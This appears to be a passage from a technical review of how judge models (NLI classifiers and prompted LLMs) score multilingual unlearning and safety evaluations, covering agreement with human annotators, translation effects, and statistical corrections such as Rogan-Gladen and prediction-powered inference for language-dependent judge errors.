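Human annotators agreed with the NLI model on 92% of the Turkish samples, 85% of the Russian ones, and 87% to 93% in the other three languages. ROUGE agreed with the annotators on only 62% to 68% of samples in English, Chinese and German. These results are encouraging, but the check was small, with one annotator and a stated 50 samples per language. A team looking for forbidden claims would also need separate rates for missed and false matches, which the published figures don't include.

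An 11% average error rate matters little for the largest effects Xiang and colleagues report. When they trained a model on the facts in Turkish and then unlearned them in English, its Turkish score fell from 99 to 44, which is too large a drop for any plausible judge error to explain. Many of the other effects are only a few points. A model trained in English scored 11 on German questions, and unlearning in English lowered that score by 7 points. Before unlearning, such a model may give wrong answers that resemble the right one, and the judge will accept some of them. After unlearning, the model mostly refuses, and a judge seldom marks a refusal as correct. Part of a small drop could therefore come from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

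These human labels are better evidence of the classifier's quality than its XNLI score would be, because Ogunade's results suggest that at least one public XLM-R classifier of this size was trained on XNLI's test pairs.

### Near-verbatim answers and paraphrases

Before unlearning, Xiang and colleagues' models scored between 82 and 99 in their training language. These scores are little evidence of how well the judge handles paraphrases, because the models had trained on the exact question-and-answer pairs for six rounds. A judge that only compared words would get both cases right for the Kuwaiti author, because the trained model's reply is identical to the reference answer, and after unlearning the model replies "I'm not the best source for that."

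ROUGE agreed with the annotators only 62% to 68% of the time. It should have agreed far more often if every sample had been either a copied answer or a refusal, which suggests that the human check included harder cases. The cut-off used to turn ROUGE's score into a verdict may also have lowered agreement. Some samples were probably wrong answers in familiar wording, like the Kuwaiti author with the wrong name. Rejecting these false matches is a real achievement for the NLI model, but recognising a fact in new words is a different skill, which the published figures don't measure separately.

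Answers in a language the model wasn't trained in are a better source of paraphrases, because the model has to compose them. The model trained in English scored 11 when it answered German questions in German, and 61 points higher when Xiang and colleagues told it to answer in English. They conclude that the model knows the facts but has trouble expressing them in German. A judge that recognises memorised English sentences but fails to recognise correct ones freshly written in German would produce the same pattern.

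That second explanation probably does not account for most of the gain, because annotators in the human check agreed with the judge on 87% of German samples. Agreement would have been much lower if the judge had missed most correct German answers, provided the samples included enough correct answers. The explanation could still account for several of the 61 points. Settling the question would require reporting the judge's sensitivity only on answers that native speakers have confirmed as correct paraphrases.

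The English stress tests raised the concern that judges miss violations worded differently from the claim. High scores on memorised answers don't reduce that concern, which is the main weakness of the unlearning evidence for a safety team.

### Unlearning benchmarks that use prompted judges

Two multilingual unlearning benchmarks from 2026 use GPT-4o-mini where Xiang and colleagues use an NLI model. For the first, *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,800 questions about invented people and translated them into nine other languages, including Bengali, Hebrew, Tamil and Albanian. They translate both the model's answer and the correct answer into English with NLLB, an open translation system, and ask GPT-4o-mini whether the two mean the same. They say they translate to reduce ambiguity when judging text in low-resource languages.

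Translation may have affected one result from Hwang and colleagues, who measure persistence, the share of facts judged forgotten in one language that the model still gives in others. When NPO was used to unlearn 3% of the facts, persistence was 0.17 for facts judged forgotten in English and between 0.34 and 0.44 for the other seven training languages. Unlearning may have been more thorough when it worked in English. But a bad translation can make a correct answer look wrong in Tamil, a risk that English answers don't carry. The fact then counts as forgotten in Tamil while the model still gives it in English, which raises persistence for Tamil.

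The second benchmark, *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 languages and has no translation step in its scoring formula. It argues for a prompted judge because unlearned models sometimes switch languages. In one example, a model asked in English gives the key word in Spanish, "lobos" instead of "wolves". The fact has leaked, but ROUGE finds no match for the word.

That is a good argument against counting words, but not against NLI. A multilingual entailment judge may well recognise "lobos", because it was pretrained on both languages. Neither benchmark's stated reason is evidence that a prompted judge is more accurate than an NLI model on the same answers. Mixed-language outputs are common enough that a team should include some when it tests its judge, especially if it translates outputs and then judges them with an English-only model.

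*μ²-Bench* also shows why it helps to judge a model's output. Some evaluators measure only the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which can fall while the model still gives that answer. In one setting, a method called LingTea reduced that probability score from 100 to 45, yet GPT-4o-mini judged 92% of the model's answers in the training languages equivalent to the correct ones.

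### Human audits of prompted judges

Prompted judges are a useful standard for entailment judges only if they are reliable themselves. Government AI institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and the UK, ran the broadest test of this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave two open models prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking in ten languages. A third language model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people then labelled the same responses.

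The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay the figure was 5% or less. The order doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language, since disagreement was far higher in Japanese than in Kiswahili. Different institutes labelled different languages, so stricter annotators may explain part of the spread. The Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property, not jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages where it was tested.

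The prompted judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them on about 21%. The prompted judge was barely better than that if the Japanese responses were typical, though its advantage was somewhat larger if they were worse than average.

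The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted these responses. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about testing its DNA. The response explained what the test requires and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted it for being factual and cautious, while the human annotator thought the detail and tone encouraged the test.

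An entailment judge could avoid some of these errors. If an output warns that medicines can be risky and then says that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, it still contains the forbidden claim, and the warning won't affect that claim's score if the judge scores each sentence separately. The hair example is harder because its problem is encouragement, and every sentence in it may be true. An entailment judge would also pass it unless someone had listed a claim about testing other people's hair.

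Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, ran a similar audit in 12 South Asian languages. They collected 60,000 responses from ten language models. GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

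GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators was 0.64, or 0.67 if near misses count as partial agreement. The annotators' kappa with one another was also 0.67, so GPT-4o agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. If the annotators used each of the four labels about as often as GPT-4o did, chance agreement would be 0.34, and a kappa of 0.64 would mean that GPT-4o and the annotators chose the same label for about 76% of responses.

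The judge's accuracy is good enough for comparing broad rates, but it puts one of the main findings in doubt. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts got the same safety label in all 12 languages, and they interpret this as a failure of safety training to carry over between languages. If an AI system behaved identically in every language and the judge was right 76% of the time, with independent errors, all 12 labels would be right for only 0.76¹², or about 4%, of prompts. The observed rate is higher, so the judge's errors can't be independent, but they could still account for much of the apparent inconsistency.

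### Labels before and after translation

Translating every output into English is a risky way to make judging uniform if translation changes the labels. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how often this happens with responses from AI agents that fetch web pages for harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each response's harmfulness on a five-point scale, with scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then translated responses in lower-resource languages into English and labelled them again. Between 72.4% and 94.7% of the labels stayed the same, depending on the language and experiment.

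Where agreement was lowest, translation changed more than one label in four. Nawal and colleagues added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, and all three labels (the original and one from each translation) matched in 60.3% to 85.5% of cases. Changing the judge had an effect of similar size. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o agreed on 72.7% to 86.4% of labels.

The figures don't show whether the original or the translated label was better. Native speakers checked GPT-4o only in English, Chinese and Hindi, where their scores matched its scores on 85%, 81% and 78% of 400 responses per language. In Igbo or Swahili, the judge may have misread the original and understood the translation, or the translation may have lost the harmful part.

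Translation could change a verdict on a specific claim less often than a verdict on harm, because whether a text says aspirin is safe depends less on tone. But the verdict on a claim would also depend more on single words such as "not". A team can measure this with little labeling by running its entailment judge on the original and translated versions of a few hundred outputs and having native speakers label those where the verdict changes.

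### What a "pass" can hide

Nawal and colleagues also audited responses labelled "non-harmful" from four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either cited language difficulties or failed to give a usable answer. Counting these failures as non-harmful can make weak models look safe. When the harmful request was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, the small models gave harmful answers in 52.7% of the cases where they fetched the page, compared with 64.3% for English requests. For the commercial models, the rate rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in those four languages.

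An entailment judge passes refusals, corrections, gibberish and off-topic answers, as well as violations it fails to recognise. If it flags fewer responses in Swahili than in English, an increase in any of these could be the reason.

Unlearning researchers can partly check an entailment judge by also scoring the facts a model is supposed to keep. If the entailment score falls for those as well, either the model's answers have got worse or the judge is failing to detect the facts in them. A safety team could do the same with a few true statements that the AI system should make in every language, such as that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children. If the judge detects that statement in 95% of English answers but 60% of Swahili ones, the team shouldn't trust a low count of Swahili violations until someone has read the answers.

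### Different questions for different judges

The audits use different labels and different kinds of output, so their agreement rates aren't a ranking.

| Source | Judge | Question | Languages with human labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | NLI classifier | Does the answer match the fact? | 5 | 85% to 93% |
| Xiang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Does the answer match the fact? | 3 | 94% to 96% |
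| Vij and colleagues | Unnamed language model | Is the response acceptable? | 10 | 81% to at least 95% |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | Which of four safety labels fits? | 12 | About 76% (estimated from kappa) |
| Nawal and colleagues | GPT-4o | How harmful is it, from 1 to 5? | 3 | 78% to 85% |

The NLI classifier agrees with people more often than GPT-4o does in this table, but its task was much easier. It checked whether an answer gives the right name, which people can usually tell. GPT-4o had to judge whether a response encourages a crime. That is a matter of degree, and annotators in the joint exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

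Asking the judge a narrow question moves some of the difficulty to whoever writes the claims. The Canadian annotators found that, in Cantonese, the prompted judge ignored regional context and tolerated encouragement as long as the response gave no detailed steps. With an entailment judge, the claim writers would have to decide how to handle both matters. For example, the annotators note that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* expired in Canada in 2016. A forbidden claim that anyone may republish the poem could therefore be true for Cantonese speakers in Canada and false for readers elsewhere. Translating an English claim list doesn't settle such cases, because speakers of the same language can live under different laws.

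A guard model, like an entailment judge, is a fixed classifier that returns a score quickly and with little compute. Like the prompted judges in the audits, it classifies text as harmful or harmless under a policy. If all languages share one threshold, a guard model can block harmless answers in one language and let harmful ones through in another, as an entailment judge can.

The policy also limits what a guard model can find. A model with no category for medical misinformation might pass the aspirin claim in every language, and this consistency would look like reliability. But it might also catch instructions for a crime that no one had thought to put on a claim list. A team that needs both kinds of coverage can run the guard model and the entailment model together, since neither takes much compute.

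### Comparing judges on the same outputs

Xiang and colleagues' comparison of an NLI classifier with GPT-5 is the most direct evidence here, because both judged answers that people had labelled. GPT-5 judged about four more answers out of 50 correctly in both English and German. Even if it was right on every answer the NLI model got right, a gap that size would occur about one time in eight between equally good judges. Across all three languages, GPT-5 got about eight more answers right out of 150, which is better evidence of a real advantage overall but doesn't show in which language the NLI model is weakest.

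The two judges' rates also may not rest on exactly the same set of judgments. GPT-5's rates of 96%, 94% and 94% fit 50 answers per language. The NLI model's rates, such as 88.3% and 86.7%, don't correspond to any whole number out of 50, but all five fit 60. Xiang and colleagues describe them as averages across settings, which may explain the mismatch.

Judges can be compared by running them on the same outputs and checking their verdicts against native speakers' answers on whether each output states the claim. The outputs should include paraphrases, corrections, warnings followed by the claim, refusals and mixed-language text, in every language the team cares about. Each judge's threshold should be chosen on separate data. Otherwise, the results would partly reflect which threshold happened to suit the test outputs.

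Such a test can detect smaller differences between judges if it includes more violations. If two judges disagree on 10% of violations and one really catches 4 percentage points more, an evaluator needs about 480 violations per language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer are enough if the gap is larger, which may well be the case in a language like Yoruba.

Finding out whether the judges make the same mistakes requires testing them on the same outputs. If an NLI model is wrong on 12% of outputs and a prompted judge on 4%, they could both be wrong on as many as 4% of outputs or as few as none. If they are both wrong on 4%, the NLI model adds nothing to the prompted judge's accuracy. If they are never wrong on the same output, they disagree wherever either one is wrong, and people could correct every error by reading those 16% of outputs.

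## How judge errors distort comparisons between languages

Safety evaluations often summarise each language with one number, the share of outputs that the judge flags. That number depends on the judge's mistakes as well as on the AI system's behaviour. If the judge makes different mistakes in English and Swahili, the two numbers can differ even when the system behaves the same in both languages, or match even when it behaves differently.

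### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose a share p of the outputs state a forbidden claim. The judge correctly flags some of these, depending on its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags some of the harmless outputs, depending on its specificity. The reported rate, q, is the sum of the two:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A hypothetical judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 in English, and 0.70 and 0.93 in Swahili. The table shows the judge's results when the AI system behaves the same in both languages.

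| True rate in both languages | Reported in English | Reported in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 25.9% |

If the true violation rate is 5% in both languages, the system looks much less safe in Swahili than in English, but at 30% it looks less safe in English. The judge raises more false alarms in Swahili, and the reported rate depends mostly on false alarms when violations are rare. At a true rate of 5%, about two thirds of the judge's Swahili flags are wrong, compared with 30% of its English ones. The judge also misses a larger share of violations in Swahili, which matters more as violations become common. The two effects cancel at 20%, so a comparison at that rate would not reveal the errors.

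*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. The invented judge overstates violation rates when the true rate is below about 17% in English or 19% in Swahili, and understates them when it is higher. Most violation rates are probably well below these thresholds, so overstatement is the more likely error.

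Judge errors distort a comparison less when the error rates are the same in both languages. The gap between the reported rates is then the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If both languages had the Swahili error rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.3 points, but the languages would still be in the right order.

A reported rate can also be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong, because false positives and false negatives can offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. The two kinds of error may no longer offset each other if the true rate changes.

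Vij and colleagues report that, in the ten-language exercise run by government AI institutes, both tested models scored within about 10% to 15% of their English results in every language when humans labelled the responses. The prompted judge's labels differed from the human labels on up to 18.9% of responses in a language. Some of those disagreements cancel out, but the rest could create or hide a gap of 10% to 15% between a language and English.

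### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Grouping the terms that contain p gives:

q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the English estimate is (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 and the Swahili one is (0.1015 − 0.07)/0.63. Both equal 0.05, the true rate.

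The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. Because the formula divides by J, a low J magnifies errors in the other figures. If the evaluator's estimate of specificity is off by 1 percentage point, a corrected rate of 5% moves by about 1.1 points in English and 1.5 in Swahili.

Small audits can produce impossible corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate for one dataset was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. With three labels, a single mistake puts specificity at 67%. At that specificity, the judge would flag a third of all harmless outputs, so the formula gives a negative corrected rate whenever the reported rate is below 33%.

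Evaluators often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this after using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Human labels on 164 pairs put the model's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%, so any reported rate below 3.2% became zero. In a safety evaluation, such a zero means there were too few flags to distinguish violations from false alarms, which is a much weaker result than finding no violations.

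The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### How many labels each language needs

The uncertainty of a corrected rate comes from three samples: the n outputs that only the judge has labelled, the m₀ harmless outputs used to measure specificity, and the m₁ violations used to measure sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give the variance, from which the approximate 95% margin of error is:

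margin = (1.96 / J) × √[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ]

The table applies this to the invented judge, with 10,000 judged outputs per language. Margins are in percentage points.

| Labelled violations | Labelled harmless outputs | English, true rate 5% | Swahili, true rate 5% | English, true rate 30% | Swahili, true rate 30% |
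|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±3.0 | ±7.6 | ±3.1 | ±7.1 |
| 400 | 400 | ±1.6 | ±3.9 | ±1.8 | ±3.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±1.1 | ±2.7 | ±2.3 | ±4.8 |
| 400 | 1,000 | ±1.1 | ±2.6 | ±1.6 | ±3.1 |

With 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled harmless outputs, the Swahili estimate at a true rate of 5% could fall anywhere from zero to 12.6%, a range too wide to be useful. When violations are rare, the team needs only about 100 labelled violations per language but 1,000 or more labelled harmless outputs. When violations are common, it needs about 400 labelled violations. For a fixed number of labels, the best split in the Swahili example is about eleven harmless outputs per violation at a true rate of 5%, and nearly equal numbers at 30%. Lee and colleagues' shortcut for choosing the split assumes a nearly perfect judge and would give only four to one at 5%.

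A comparison between two languages combines the uncertainty in both estimates. With 100 violations and 1,000 harmless outputs labelled in each language, the estimated difference between English and Swahili has a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points at a violation rate of 5%. An evaluator couldn't reliably distinguish a true rate of 7% in one language from 5% in the other.

If 5% of outputs are violations, people have to read about 2,000 random outputs to find 100 of them. Reading only the flagged outputs is faster, but it leaves out the violations that the judge missed, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. A team can instead read a large share of the flagged outputs and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the labels to undo the uneven sampling.

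### Combining the judge with human labels

If people have to label a random sample anyway, the team could ignore the judge and report the share of violations they found. In some cases this is more accurate than correcting the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both sources. It takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the judge's average error in the human sample:

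p = q − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

If the judge flags 10.2% of the sample and people find violations in 5.0%, PPI lowers the judge's rate on the remaining outputs by 5.2 points. A refinement called PPI++ uses the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

p = human rate in the sample + λ × (q − judge's rate in the sample)

The judge has no influence when λ = 0, and the formula is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The method sets λ to minimise the variance, so λ is close to zero for a judge that is close to guessing.

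*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies the paper's formulas to the invented judge at a true rate of 5%. People label 1,000 random outputs in each language, and the judge alone labels another 10,000.

| Method | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.4 | ±1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.2 | ±2.8 |
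| PPI | ±1.1 | ±1.8 |
| PPI++ | ±0.9 | ±1.2 |

In Swahili, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is twice as uncertain as an estimate made directly from the human labels used to calculate it. PPI++ does best in both languages, but the judge contributes much less in Swahili. The PPI++ estimate is as precise as one from about 2,260 human labels in English and 1,230 in Swahili. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on human labels in the languages where the judge is weak.

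Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They treated 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as the labelled sample. On average, the 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which covers most of the possible range, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the difference would be smaller with good judges.

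Lee and colleagues compared seven prompted judges on votes from the same website. None was accurate enough for a Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat one based on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

### When the audit doesn't match the outputs

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the audit as in use. The audit can contain any share of violations, so a team can add extra violations to it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need these rates to match, but the audit has to be a random sample of the outputs under study.

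For example, a team might build a Swahili audit from 500 violations and 500 harmless outputs. The invented judge would flag 385 of these 1,000 outputs, or 38.5%, although half are violations. PPI would add the 11.5-point shortfall to the reported 10.2%, giving 21.7%. Rogan–Gladen would recover the true 5% from the same audit if the added violations were as hard to recognise as real ones. That is doubtful if someone wrote them by lightly rewording the claims.

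Reusing error rates measured on another AI system is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
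|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the result worse than no correction, and the interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ at least picked the right model, but it overstated the lead. On mathematics questions, where the judge was more consistent, sharing error rates still made one of two almost equally accurate models look clearly better. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval.

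The same can happen when a team uses English error rates to correct Swahili results. In the invented example, this gives a corrected Swahili rate of 9.3%, against 5% in English. This correction widens the false gap between the languages from 3.8 points to 4.3.

A new version of the AI system can make an old audit unusable even in the same language. In the data from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 for one pair of chatbots and 0.44 for another. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 votes, so part of the difference may be chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that agreement between safety judges depends heavily on the language and style of the response.

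Translated audit data causes a similar mismatch. NLI classifiers scored higher on translated Basque than on native Basque, so an audit of translated text may overstate a judge's accuracy. Suppose the audit estimates the Swahili judge's sensitivity at 0.85 and its specificity at 0.97, when the real figures on native text are 0.70 and 0.93. Correcting the observed rate of 10.15% then gives (0.1015 − 0.03)/0.82, or 8.7%, which removes less than a third of the error.

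Published audits seldom contain what an evaluator needs to correct for judge errors. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that people labelled 1,280 samples, or 128 per language if evenly divided, and agreed with the judge on more than 92% on average across ten languages. An agreement rate isn't enough for a correction, because judges with the same agreement can overstate the violation rate by different amounts. If 5% of outputs are true violations, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.35 and a specificity of 0.95 would reach 92% agreement and flag 6.5% of outputs. A judge that caught every violation and wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless outputs would also reach 92% agreement, but would flag 13% of outputs.

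Multilingual studies often don't check their judges thoroughly against human labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* (2026) surveys 33 papers and finds that researchers tend to trust judges too much.

Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A team that keeps labelling Swahili outputs until the rate looks acceptable breaks this assumption. Newer versions can handle some forms of adaptive labelling, but the team has to plan for it.

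### How false alarms accumulate

A judge that scores an output sentence by sentence and keeps the highest score has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-sentence outputs that it flags is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A specificity of 99% per sentence falls to 82% per output, so putting the sentence-level figure into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a badly wrong answer. *Catching One in Five* warns about a similar mismatch, between a sensitivity measured per defect type and a rate reported per conversation turn.

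Output length alone can create a difference in measured safety between languages. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences will flag about 10% of harmless 10-sentence outputs and 26% of harmless 30-sentence ones. If an AI system gives longer answers in English than in Swahili, English will look less safe. Refusals are usually short, so a language with more refusals will also have fewer false alarms. Software that treats a Hindi paragraph as one sentence also reduces false alarms, because the judge checks fewer sentences.

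Long outputs can also raise measured sensitivity through false alarms. Suppose the judge recognises the violating sentence 70% of the time. In a 20-sentence output, when the judge misses that sentence, it sometimes flags the output because of a false alarm on one of the other 19. This raises measured sensitivity to about 75%.

Each additional forbidden claim adds another check per sentence. With 50 claims, the judge makes 1,000 checks on a 20-sentence output. Even if it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 checks on harmless text, it will flag about 10% of harmless outputs. Keeping the share of harmless outputs flagged at 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 checks.

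Real errors aren't independent, because a claim with misleading wording may raise false alarms on many sentences in the same output, which still counts as one flagged output. The true false-alarm rate for a 20-sentence output could therefore be anywhere between 1% and about 20%. Evaluators can measure specificity directly on whole outputs, with the full claim list and the splitting rules they will use later. They need to repeat the measurement if they add claims or a new version of the AI system writes longer answers.

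### One threshold or one per language

Raising the entailment threshold reduces false alarms but makes the judge miss more violations. Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise one of these error rates across languages, but generally not both.

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) describes two ways to limit false alarms when detecting watermarks in AI-written text. One sets a separate threshold for each language, using unmarked text in that language. The other sets a single threshold using unmarked text from all languages together, which can leave the false alarm rate above the limit in some languages and below it in others. Safety teams could use the first approach with little effort, because harmless outputs are plentiful in every language.

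Equal false alarm rates don't make the reported rates comparable, though. Suppose a higher threshold raises the Swahili judge's specificity from 0.93 to 0.98, the same as in English, and lowers its sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.50. At a true violation rate of 5%, the reported rates are 4.4% in Swahili and 6.4% in English. At 30%, they are 16.4% and 28.4%. Swahili, where the judge misses more violations, now looks safer at every true rate, so the evaluator still has to correct the results.

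The best threshold also depends on the purpose. With 100 violations and 1,000 harmless outputs labelled, and a corrected Swahili rate of 5%, the higher threshold reduces the margin of error from ±2.7 to ±2.2 points because it removes most of the false alarms. A team that wants to find and block individual violations would probably prefer the lower threshold, which catches 70% of them.

Thresholds fitted on small samples are unreliable. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial decision models, looking for thresholds at which at most 5% of accepted answers were wrong. On XNLI, the threshold chosen on English pairs missed this target on new pairs in all 15 languages, including English. On MASSIVE, the test of what users want from an assistant, it missed the target in 12 of 51 languages.

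Thresholds fitted separately for each MASSIVE language on about 80 labels still missed the target in 47% of random splits, because a threshold that only just meets a target on one sample is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on the next. A statistical test can add a safety margin, but it needs more data. Even with no errors, a team needs 45 accepted answers to be 90% confident that the error rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.10. With 300 labels per language, the test yielded an acceptable threshold in 63%, 55% and 11% of cases for the three models. With 500, the rates were 87%, 78% and 18%.

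These targets concern the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on how common each answer is. A safety team that sets a threshold by the share of wrong flags would have to revise it whenever the violation rate changed. A threshold based on the false alarm rate among harmless outputs would not need revising for this reason.

A safety limit on the reported rate also needs a different value in each language. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's reported rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. With the original error rates, a true limit of 5% corresponds to reported rates of 6.4% in English and 10.2% in Swahili. If 100 violations and 1,000 harmless outputs are labelled per language, the allowance for uncertainty lowers these limits to about 5.6% in English and 8.7% in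 Swahili. The AI system passes in a language if the judge flags a smaller share of its outputs than that language's limit.

The system has an even chance of passing if its true violation rate is about 4.0% in English but 2.8% in Swahili. The test is stricter in Swahili only because the judge is less accurate there. More human labels would narrow this difference. Using a single limit of 5.6% for both languages instead would fail the system in Swahili even if it never stated a forbidden claim, because the judge's false alarms alone would produce a rate of 7%.
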